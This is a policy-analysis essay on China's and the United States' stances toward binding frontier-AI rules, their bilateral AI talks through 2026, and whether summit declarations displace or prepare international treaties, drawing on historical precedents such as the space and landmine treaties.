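China does not object to binding rules on digital technology in principle. It backed the UN cybercrime convention from the start and signed it in October 2025. But that convention mostly helps governments pursue criminals. It places few limits on what a state's own companies may build, and such limits are the purpose of a treaty on frontier AI.

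In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's government published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of the points concern development, including infrastructure, data, common standards, energy use and help for poorer countries. The point on safety covers risk assessment, a system for testing and evaluation, and sharing information about threats. China also promised to support the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance.

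At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The government said the organisation would promote joint innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and help governments coordinate their rules and standards. It would not inspect developers. China presents the plan as a complement to the UN, but a separate body based in Shanghai would also give China the kind of influence over the agenda that Britain, France and India had as summit hosts.

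### Equal access and the chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced his initiative. The timing was presumably a coincidence, but the initiative clearly responds to the controls. In it, China opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and it opposes disrupting supply chains through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It argues that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI.

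This is partly self-interest presented as a principle, but it creates a real problem for treaty designers. Whether China would gain or lose from a limit depends on the kind of limit.

Suppose the leading American developer trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the leading Chinese developer uses 10<sup>25</sup>. If a treaty fixes the cap at 10<sup>26</sup>, both can grow until they reach it, and the American advantage in computing power disappears. If the treaty instead lets each developer double its training compute every year, they reach 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years, and the American developer keeps its five-to-one lead.

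The treaty letter before Bletchley proposed fixed caps, which should have appealed to a country that was behind. A limit on yearly growth, which OpenAI's leaders had suggested, would tend to preserve the advantage of whoever was ahead. But a fixed cap would help China only if its developers could get enough chips to reach it, and American companies could not legally sell H100s to China. From Beijing's point of view, a cap combined with export controls would have made the American lead permanent.

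The obvious bargain would be for China to get advanced chips in exchange for letting outsiders inspect how its developers use them. Neither government is known to have offered this. The United States used its chip export controls to slow Chinese AI without needing China's consent, so it would have had to trust the inspections a great deal before giving up the controls.

By 2026, American chip export controls had become more negotiable. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 with a licence but had placed few orders because China was building up its own chip industry. He thought China was probably "many years behind" in chips. If Chinese chips catch up, access to American ones will be a weaker inducement. The controls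 still mattered in spring 2026, when CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) described Beijing as trying to head off new American tariffs and export controls.

### Inspection and other checks

China has said much more about testing AI than about letting foreigners check the results. In its 2023 initiative, China called for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. In its 2025 plan, it also proposed exploring ways to trace how AI services are used. Chinese organisations could do all of this checking themselves. None of China's three main proposals would give international inspectors access to a Chinese data centre or laboratory.

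China's record in arms control is mixed, so one cannot assume it would have refused binding terms on AI. It has accepted hundreds of international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has also long called for a binding protocol with verification for the Biological Weapons Convention, a plan the United States rejected in 2001. But it refused to join American–Russian talks on limiting nuclear arsenals in 2019 and 2020, arguing that its own arsenal was far smaller. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

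Nuclear arms control is the closest parallel to AI. China was behind the leading nuclear powers and did not want limits or scrutiny until they had made deep cuts. It was also willing to give up arms control talks to make a point about an unrelated issue. Any dispute over Taiwan would have put an AI agreement at the same risk.

A dispute over chips in 2025 gives a more direct clue to how China might view verification. American lawmakers wanted exported AI chips to report their location to help stop smuggling, and some researchers think the same technology could be used to verify a treaty. In July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing the lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China would have less reason to object to tracking it had agreed to than to tracking imposed by a rival, but it would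 probably insist on knowing exactly what any such device could do, and perhaps on building it itself.

### What China's signature at Bletchley showed

By signing the Bletchley Declaration, China accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This was a significant concession to the hosts' view of the problem, and it is evidence against the idea that China regarded catastrophic risk as a Western distraction. China's representative, vice-minister Wu Zhaohui, repeated in his speech that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI.

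The text China signed contained no limits, so signing it did not show whether China would accept any. China also took no part in the second day's more specific testing arrangement.

China signed none of the three government texts in Seoul, then endorsed the Paris statement in 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration in 2026. The two texts it endorsed were broad and had the most signatories, while the ones it did not sign set more precise tasks. This pattern may reflect which countries were involved as much as what the texts said. The testing arrangement and the Seoul leaders' declaration came from a group of American partners, and it is unclear whether anyone asked China to sign them.

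There is better evidence that Chinese officials took the risks seriously. In September 2024, a national standards committee published a safety framework that includes the possibility of people losing control of AI, and it released a second version a year later. Prominent Chinese scientists went further. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Bengio and others in calling on governments to require registration of models above a set capability threshold. The Chinese government did not adopt that proposal as its international position.

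### One meeting in Geneva and one sentence in Lima

At the time of the Bletchley summit, the United States and China could barely discuss military matters. China had cut off senior military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

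Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The South China Morning Post had reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced only that their governments would hold talks on AI.

| Date | Place | Outcome on AI | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside | The governments will hold talks | Separate readouts |
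| May 2024 | Geneva | No agreement announced | Separate readouts |
| November 2024 | Lima | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate readouts with the same point |
| May 2026 | Beijing | A dialogue between the governments | Statement by China's foreign ministry |
| September 2026 | Washington | Terms for the dialogue, and a channel for incidents | Separate summaries with similar wording |
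| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Humans stay involved in major military actions | A television interview with Bessent |

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for talks on AI on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The American officials wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and had told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. They also raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement, and there is no record of a second round before Biden left office.

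Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the only concrete result of the talks under Biden. The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise publicly in 2022, and a State Department official had urged China and Russia in May 2024 to match it. Agreeing on this one sentence took a year from the Woodside meeting, even though neither side appears to have wanted a different policy.

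The sentence also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI that detects an attack, recommends targets or advises the person who decides. Neither side could easily check whether the other was complying. Malay Mail (2026) reported that little further cooperation on AI had followed by May 2026.

### Beijing in May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Biden and Xi had made a similar agreement at Woodside two and a half years earlier.

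The agenda may have been more specific, however. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the visit with helping to move AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it also said the two sides had narrowed their topics to three specific risks, including unexpected failures or loss of control. Analysts quoted by Malay Mail said Trump and Xi shared worries about autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and AI-designed bioweapons.

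The dispute over technology had not eased. Shortly before the visit, the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the visit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

### Washington in September 2026

Officials prepared further for the next meeting. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI alongside trade in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Their teams talked about sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

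Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own summary of the outcome. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passage on AI from each summary.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
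| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

The U.S. and Chinese accounts match on every point of substance. This suggests that officials had negotiated the wording, because the two sides' accounts of their 2024 talks in Geneva had differed in substance. The new accounts differ most visibly in what they call AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's announcement that both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese summary still used "AI".

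Neither government said in its summary how the channel would work. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. An American official could not learn from either summary whether to report a case like the Hugging Face breach to Beijing, or how soon.

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two countries set up that hotline under a memorandum signed in 1963, which specified the cable route and the equipment. In 1971, they added a binding agreement to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. Washington and Beijing could make similar agreements on AI without limiting what their developers do, but so far they have published only one sentence each. A channel also helps only if both sides answer, which Beijing did not do during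 the balloon affair.

The presidents' own accounts of the talks differed more. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, in which Xi urged the two countries to "draw on each other’s strengths, not guard against each other". This was presumably aimed at the export controls. He also wanted them to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and keep it under human control. According to the same readout, Trump agreed that the two countries should strengthen cooperation because AI "concerns the future of humanity".

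Trump had struck a different tone a few hours earlier, posting that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. The Chinese readout does not confirm his claim about China but is consistent with it, since Xi asked for dialogue and joint action against misuse, not for limits on development.

CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in the article valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

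### Shenzhen in November 2026

According to The Straits Times, Bessent said before the third meeting that he wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to compare testing methods and ways of keeping human judgement in command of AI. He also warned against illusions about how far their interests would coincide.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' report of the interview, as carried by AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans are involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI must not be autonomous "for major military actions", and neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

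A drone that picks and attacks a single target without human approval would violate the first version but perhaps not the other two. Under the third, a commander who approved an operation at the start might comply even if AI made every later decision.

No published text shows which version the presidents agreed on. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions, and it does not name the AI dialogue or the incident channel. In it, Xi called for closer communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" and for AI to remain under human control, which was already Chinese policy in October 2023. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would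 work.

Bessent took part in the trip and described the understanding in detail, so he probably did not invent it. But he is a finance minister recounting a conversation to a business channel, and China has not publicly confirmed his account. The Lima understanding is better supported because both governments published the same point, but it covers only nuclear weapons.

On Monday, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. In his CNBC interview, Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

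Xi asked in Shenzhen for coordination, which Trump had already accepted, and not for the global regulation that Trump rejected. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) nevertheless presented the two presidents' approaches as a contrast, and their language was very different.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle a round of tariff cuts and the future of a trade-war truce there. AI could also come up, but it would compete for time with a crowded trade agenda.

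### What the talks suggest about 2023

An optimist can point out that China and the United States have reached agreements whenever they saw a shared danger and a remedy that required little of them. They agreed on nuclear weapons in 2024 and on an incident channel in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real systems. If leaders had recognised the danger earlier, they might have agreed sooner, and perhaps in binding form.

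A pessimist can answer that those incidents did not lead either government to accept a limit on development. None of the six meetings since Woodside produced a threshold, a cap, a pause or an inspection. China, like the United States, did not join the mostly European call for binding safety measures in September 2026. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both value AI as a means of competing, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

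Both are right, but about different kinds of agreement. Nothing the United States and China have agreed on restricts what their developers can build. An agreement without such restrictions might have been possible in 2023, but even this is uncertain, because the two countries were apparently discussing the nuclear pledge before they met at Woodside and still took another year to agree on it.

The 2026 talks are also better evidence about China than about the United States. Trump's refusals are weak evidence of what Biden would have done, but Xi led China in both periods, and his public position has hardly changed: human control, equal access, a leading role for the UN and no exclusive groups. It is therefore unlikely that China was ready to accept much stricter terms in 2023 and then changed its mind.

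One thing that did change was how far behind China felt. Clifford thought that feeling behind made Beijing more willing to talk in late 2023, and a fixed cap on computing power would have restrained American companies first. If China ever had a selfish reason to accept limits, it was probably then. But the United States had just tightened its chip controls, and it would have had to relax them to make the cap worthwhile for China. No American government is known to have offered that bargain, so there is no record of China refusing it.

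## Whether nonbinding declarations replace treaties or prepare them

Neither Washington nor Beijing offered to accept binding limits on frontier AI in 2023. Their positions might have shifted during negotiations, but no government started any. According to the displacement claim, the summits are part of the reason no negotiations began.

### How a declaration might displace a treaty

Nobody has to shelve a draft treaty for displacement to happen. As a chain of causes, the argument runs like this:

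1. Leaders can give AI only a little of their attention, and their diplomats have limited time.
2. A summit declaration lets leaders show that they have acted.
3. The pressure on them to do more then falls.
4. No government makes the effort to win a negotiating mandate.

Any step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. For example, a declaration may satisfy leaders but not campaigners, in which case the pressure for a treaty does not fall.

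Critics of the AI summits rarely explain each step by which nonbinding declarations would replace treaties. Csernatoni (2024) comes closest in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, warning that the summits risked becoming a spectacle in which "symbolic gestures obscure the pressing need" for enforceable global rules. But in the same article she wanted summits to be "launchpads for binding international agreements", so her complaint was about how governments had used them.

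Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* was angrier, describing the summit as a "pantomime of progress" and calling for an end to nonbinding commitments. Yet it praised Bletchley for taking catastrophic risks seriously and Seoul for its work on thresholds, which suggests that the problems began with Paris, the third summit. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* reported a similar view from Max Tegmark, who thought the Paris summit should have turned the companies' voluntary commitments into requirements.

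Before the Bletchley summit, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) ranked the summit's possible outcomes and put voluntary measures in the lowest category, "insufficient". An "adequate" outcome required governments to accept that continued frontier development posed a risk of extinction, agree in principle to limit it, and make an international regime a priority. The Bletchley Declaration did none of these things, although it mentioned catastrophic harm.

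They also argued that governments had only a "fleeting window of opportunity" while AI was powerful enough to worry people but not yet to cause extinction, few companies could build frontier models, and the hardware was expensive and concentrated in a few places. If they were right, a declaration could do harm just by using up that time. But the time would have passed without the summits too, so the harm depends on whether governments would otherwise have used it better.

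PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, took the opposite view of summits. Its main goal in 2023 was to persuade a government to hold one, because it believed that countries had to meet in person to negotiate a treaty. In May 2024 it protested to get ministers to attend the Seoul summit and start treaty talks there. The summits did take up some campaigners' effort, but PauseAI worked on them because it saw them as the way to a treaty.

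### How a declaration might prepare one

The same meeting could instead lead toward a treaty. In that case, governments agree on a description of the problem and set up bodies to supply shared evidence. They try some procedures voluntarily and learn how burdensome they are. When somebody later proposes a treaty, the negotiators have less left to argue about and know each other better.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) made the most detailed case for this view a month before the Paris summit. It credited the series with the international scientific report, new safety institutes and the company commitments, which the EU's code of practice then built on. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues said regular meetings helped because companies that had made a promise in Seoul had to present their frameworks by the next summit. They also thought the summits had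 given safety teams inside AI companies more influence.

These writers were not neutral, since organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo, and one of its many co-authors, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the scientific report. Most of their examples are sound, and California and the EU have since given safety frameworks legal weight. But the examples concern scientists, companies and domestic rules, and none shows a government moving closer to accepting a duty towards other governments.

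Others made more modest claims. The Carnegie Endowment thought in November 2023 that the trust built around Bletchley was arguably as important as the commitments. Many of the digital ministers who attended were their countries' first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggested that governments could use the summits to harmonise their domestic rules while working towards stronger institutions.

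Velasco and colleagues also saw that preparation could stall. They warned that the summits' focus might drift and recommended a small permanent staff, joint planning by three successive hosts, and a core track on advanced AI for the countries and companies that build it. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration set up such a track.

### When soft law leads to hard law

Legal scholars call nonbinding texts, and binding ones that are vague or leave enforcement to nobody, soft law. Shaffer and Pollack summarise three routes to stronger rules that the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal identified:

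- States adopt a framework convention and make it more precise later.
- A small group of states adopts a treaty and others join over time.
- States start with a nonbinding text and turn its content into binding commitments.

States can combine these routes. Abbott and Snidal wrote that governments sometimes design a soft text as "a way station to harder legalization" but often prefer one for its own sake. A government that signed the Bletchley Declaration could have had either intention.

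Climate policy followed the first route. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) traces it from the 1972 Stockholm conference through the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio and the binding Kyoto Protocol of 1997 to the Paris Agreement of 2015. A treaty that governments signed at Rio, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, created the yearly climate conferences, though Perlo credits the Rio declaration. The climate negotiators who met in Berlin in 1995 therefore already had a treaty and a standing body through which to strengthen it, while the AI summits had neither.

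Perlo wanted governments to start serious discussions on binding agreements at the next AI summit, even if only to have draft text ready when the risks became clearer. He also took a warning from the Kyoto Protocol, whose negotiators he thought had been too optimistic about what governments could get approved at home. The protocol did not require China to cut its emissions, which helped turn American politicians against it, and the United States never ratified it.

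Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to reinforce each other mainly where powerful states agree on a common approach, a condition that the optimistic account of soft law leaves out. Where powerful states disagree about who should bear the burdens, each will tend to promote texts in whichever forum suits it, partly to weaken the other side's rules.

Much writing on international agreements treats cheating as the main obstacle. In this account, all states gain if they all cooperate, but each does better by secretly breaking the rules, so the remedy is monitoring. Shaffer and Pollack point out that states may also disagree about which deal to make.

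Suppose a leading AI power and a country that is behind would both rather have a limit on training runs than none. A fixed cap is worth 3 to the country that is behind and 2 to the leader. A limit on yearly growth is worth 2 to the country that is behind and 3 to the leader. No deal is worth 0 to both. The countries disagree over which limit to choose, and inspectors cannot settle that because neither side is cheating. Both would sign a declaration in favour of "appropriate limits", but they would still disagree over which limit to adopt.

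Real negotiations on frontier AI would face both problems. The example still shows why some of the summits' work was more useful preparation than the rest. Shared evidence and testing methods can help governments agree on how large a risk is and detect cheating, but they don't settle how to divide the burden of a limit.

Shaffer and Pollack's idea that states use soft law to oppose stricter rules also has an example in AI: the American declaration of June 2026 against restrictive approaches. Such a declaration does not prepare a treaty and could make one less likely, because governments that endorse it can cite it when others ask for limits.

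### Five earlier declarations

Governments have often started with a nonbinding text. In four of the five cases below, a treaty followed.

| Subject | Nonbinding text | Treaty opened for signature | Interval | Entry into force | Whether the US and China are parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space | 1963 | 1967 | 3 years | 1967 | Both |
| Human rights | 1948 | 1966 (two treaties) | 18 years | 1976 | The US joined one, China the other |
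| Trade in hazardous chemicals | 1989 | 1998 | 9 years | 2004 | China only |
| Landmines | 1996 | 1997 | 14 months | 1999 | Neither |
| Forests | 1992 | None | 34 years so far | None | No treaty |

The UN General Assembly unanimously adopted its declaration on outer space in December 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union had both said that autumn that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Each submitted a draft treaty in June 1966, and the final text repeated several of the declaration's principles almost word for word, including the ban on national claims to territory in space. The two powers gave up little that they wanted, because the treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit but does not prohibit a nuclear missile from passing through space on the way to a target.

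The human rights treaties took much longer, although the UN's human rights commission decided to draft a binding text in 1947, before the Universal Declaration was finished. Western governments cared most about civil and political rights, while the Soviet bloc stressed economic and social ones, and in 1952 the General Assembly decided to split the project into two treaties. The following year, when many senators wanted to limit the president's power to make treaties, the Eisenhower administration announced that the United States would not join. The commission finished its drafts in 1954, but governments did not agree on the final texts until 1966. Newly independent countries, which had joined the UN in large numbers around 1960, helped get them adopted.

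Under the procedure in the 1989 chemicals text, when a country banned or severely restricted a dangerous chemical for health or environmental reasons, two UN agencies passed the information on, and importing countries could say whether they still wanted to import the chemical. Exporting countries were supposed to respect the answer. After several years, governments knew how the procedure worked and what it cost, and in 1996 they began negotiating a treaty that made it binding. Chemical companies could accept the treaty because one international procedure was easier to follow than differing national export bans.

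The landmines campaign was quick because its leaders stopped waiting for the major military powers. Talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, had ended in May 1996 with new restrictions but no ban. Canada then invited countries that supported a ban to a meeting in Ottawa. In October, 50 governments endorsed a declaration that called for a binding treaty as soon as possible, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return and sign one by the end of the following year. Austria had a draft treaty, and a large international campaign kept pressing governments to agree to a ban. The other governments refused an American request to exempt Korea, and 122 countries signed in December 1997 without the United States, Russia or China.

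Many rich countries wanted a forest treaty at the Earth Summit in 1992. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused because they saw limits on using their own forests as a threat to their sovereignty and development. The summit instead adopted a set of principles whose official title begins "Non-legally binding". Governments later created a series of panels and a permanent UN forum on forests, and in 2007 they agreed on another nonbinding text.

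The forest principles did not displace the treaty at first, since it had already failed when governments settled for them. The forum may well have displaced a treaty later. For decades, governments that opposed a treaty could cite the forum as evidence that the world was dealing with deforestation, and diplomats who wanted one had to spend their time there. But the original objection to a treaty never went away, so it is hard to say how much the forum itself contributed to the lack of one.

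### What the successes had in common with Bletchley

The landmines declaration came with a deadline for a treaty, and the UN had already decided to draft a human rights treaty when it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Bletchley Declaration had no treaty deadline and followed no decision to draft a treaty. Unlike the chemicals text, it also contained no procedure that a treaty could simply make binding. The smaller group's testing arrangement came closest, but it left the details open.

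Bletchley looks most like the space declaration, because in each case the two leading powers endorsed a text on a technology they were competing over. But the space declaration contained specific rules that both powers were ready to follow, such as the one on territorial claims. At Bletchley, the United States and China accepted a description of the danger, but the declaration set no rules about what they could build.

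Too little time has passed to count against the summits. In early December 2026, the Bletchley Declaration is three years and one month old, almost exactly the age of the space declaration when the space treaty opened for signature. However, the United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed draft treaties by two and a half years after the space declaration. No government had published a draft treaty on frontier AI by the same point after Bletchley, in May 2026.

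The later history casts more doubt on the argument that declarations prepare treaties. The space treaty kept the language of the declaration before it, but governments had dropped Bletchley's language on frontier AI by the Paris summit. The International AI Safety Report and the safety institutes' joint tests would be more useful to a negotiator starting work today than the two latest declarations.

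### Why the success rate means little

Treaties followed in four of the five cases, but people remember these declarations largely for that reason, so the sample overstates how often declarations lead to treaties. The UN General Assembly alone adopts hundreds of resolutions a year, most of which lead to no treaty and were never meant to.

A selection like this can greatly overstate how often declarations lead to treaties. Suppose governments issue 100 declarations on new problems, and ten of them lead to treaties within 20 years. Someone who picks four of the ten successes and one of the 90 failures would calculate a success rate of 80%, when the true rate is 10%.

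Even the true rate at which declarations lead to treaties would not show whether declarations displace treaties. That would require a comparison with similar problems on which governments issue no declaration. If 20% of those problems led to treaties, declarations might be hindering treaties, and if only 5% did, declarations might be helping. The comparison would still be unreliable, because governments may choose declarations for precisely the problems on which they cannot agree, as they did with the forest principles.

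The same caution applies to cases that campaigners choose. PauseAI cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on persistent pollutants as examples of summits that led to treaties. Both treaties have reduced pollution, but a list of successes does not show how often governments met and agreed on nothing.

The five cases suggest that the main obstacle to a treaty is usually opposition from the states whose conduct it would limit, and that a declaration rarely removes that opposition. They also show that other states can sometimes go ahead with a treaty anyway.

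### Autonomous weapons

The closest comparison is with the talks on weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision, because those talks also concern AI and involve many of the same governments. The parties to the CCW, the convention under which the landmine talks had failed to produce a ban, decided in 2013 to start discussing these weapons, but still had no treaty on them in 2026.

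In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* advised Britain to leave autonomous weapons off the Bletchley agenda, partly because a treaty process was "already emerging" elsewhere and partly because too many subjects could hold back progress on civilian AI. The institute evidently shared the assumption behind the displacement argument, that a summit's attention is limited, so it proposed dividing the work between forums.

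Supporters of a weapons treaty had nearly all the political support that was missing for a treaty on frontier AI. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations before the November 2026 meeting in Geneva. Secretary-General Guterres had called for a binding agreement by the end of the year. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

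They did not get them. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, and decisions under the CCW require consensus, so any one country could block the outcome. On 21 November, after a week of talks, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns for stronger international law, called this "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Tired negotiators told NPR, in *Killer robots* (2026), that the agreement was better than nothing.

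This outcome weakens the displacement claim about frontier AI. Military powers blocked a treaty that a large group of governments wanted, even though a standing forum existed and there was no series of leaders' summits to displace the treaty. A proposal to limit frontier AI would probably have met similar resistance without the AI summits, since the United States and China value the technology for military and economic reasons.

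A critic could argue that long negotiations can satisfy the demand for action just as a declaration can, so a mandate to negotiate does not guarantee anything. Tegmark complained that states had agreed it was "sufficient to just talk about the issue" while autonomous weapons came into use. The 2023 American declaration on military AI looks more like an attempt to displace a treaty than anything at Bletchley does. Many governments already wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons when it was issued, and that demand persisted afterward.

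The countries that want binding rules could still negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, as the supporters of the landmine ban did in 1996, but they have not yet done so. One difference is that by 1996 landmines were already injuring thousands of civilians a year, whereas autonomous weapons are not yet widely used.

### What displacement would require for frontier AI

If the summits displaced a treaty on frontier AI, there should have been a government willing to sponsor one, a draft or at least an outline, and some effort that went into the summits instead.

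By late 2023, campaigners and academics had published several outlines of an AI treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews three drafts that would each have created a new international body. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments would not have needed an outline, because countries that share clear goals can work out the rules during negotiations. The landmines case partly supports this, since 50 governments committed to a ban before they had settled its terms. But those governments had already agreed on the main rule, and in 2023 governments had agreed on no such rule for frontier AI.

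The sponsor is harder to find, and the nearest thing to one came from France. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Anne Bouverot called, before she ran the Paris summit, for it to launch a World AI Organization that would define binding standards for AI systems and their audits. The proposal appeared in the recommendations of France's national AI commission, together with a €500 million fund for public interest AI. The Paris statement announced a platform for public interest AI but did not mention the organisation.

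Somebody close to a host government did propose binding standards, then, but they were gone by the time leaders met. This is better evidence of a lost proposal than anything known from Bletchley, though the proposal was still far from a treaty on catastrophic risk. It came from a commission, not the French government, and Bouverot was hardly an advocate of limits on frontier models. Transformer reported that she dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". France also dropped the idea from the summit that was supposed to launch it, which suggests that the host preferred other goals, not that the summit took diplomats away from treaty work elsewhere.

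There is also little evidence that the summits diverted effort from treaty work. They did not delay the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and the European officials who saw them as a distraction after Paris were not thinking of treaty talks. Much stronger evidence may yet appear, such as a memo in which a foreign ministry turned down treaty work because it was busy with a summit, or testimony from a minister who had wanted a treaty and settled for a declaration.

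The claim that declarations reduce pressure for binding rules also looks weak. People kept calling for such rules after the Bletchley Declaration, from the red lines appeal of 2025 to the mostly European one of September 2026. These demands probably grew because the technology became more alarming, though they might have grown even faster without the summits.

A milder version of the claim remains plausible. The summits gave leaders a respectable answer to the question of what they were doing about AI risk, which may have made undecided governments slower to propose a treaty. There is no record of this happening in any particular government, and such a record would be hard to find even if it had happened.

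### A treaty without the United States or China

Countries that wanted binding rules on frontier AI could have followed the example of the landmine treaty by agreeing on rules without the two leading AI powers and inviting others to join later. Most criticism of the summits overlooks this possibility, which is the second of Abbott and Snidal's routes.

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) calls a global treaty on AI "a distant dream". It recommends small expert or regional meetings as more likely to make progress, and says larger gatherings could take up their results later. It names Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland as possible champions. But it also says a global agreement is impossible without American and Chinese support, so small groups could help prepare one but could not conclude it on their own.

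Suppose the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia had agreed on a treaty in 2024. All of them had joined the Bletchley testing arrangement and signed the Seoul leaders' declaration, so they already had a common starting point. A treaty among them could have included:

- a duty to share test results and warn each other about serious incidents;
- common safety tests for any frontier model sold in their markets;
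- independent audits of developers' safety frameworks;
- a shared fund and staff for research on AI safety.

The rules on market access would have had the most force. American and Chinese developers want customers in these countries and would have had to meet the common standard to sell there. The EU's AI Act already works this way for 27 countries. A treaty could have covered more countries, reduced conflicts between national rules and made it harder for a developer to play one government off against another. Its members could also have continued the work on thresholds after the wider group of ministers dropped it.

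However, such rules apply only when a company offers a model to customers, and some of the worst dangers arise earlier, during training, testing or use inside the company. The United States and China control most of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Some of it is in data centres abroad, where a treaty could cover it, but a company could move its most sensitive training runs home. A cap on computing power would therefore have restrained the treaty's members far more than the leading developers.

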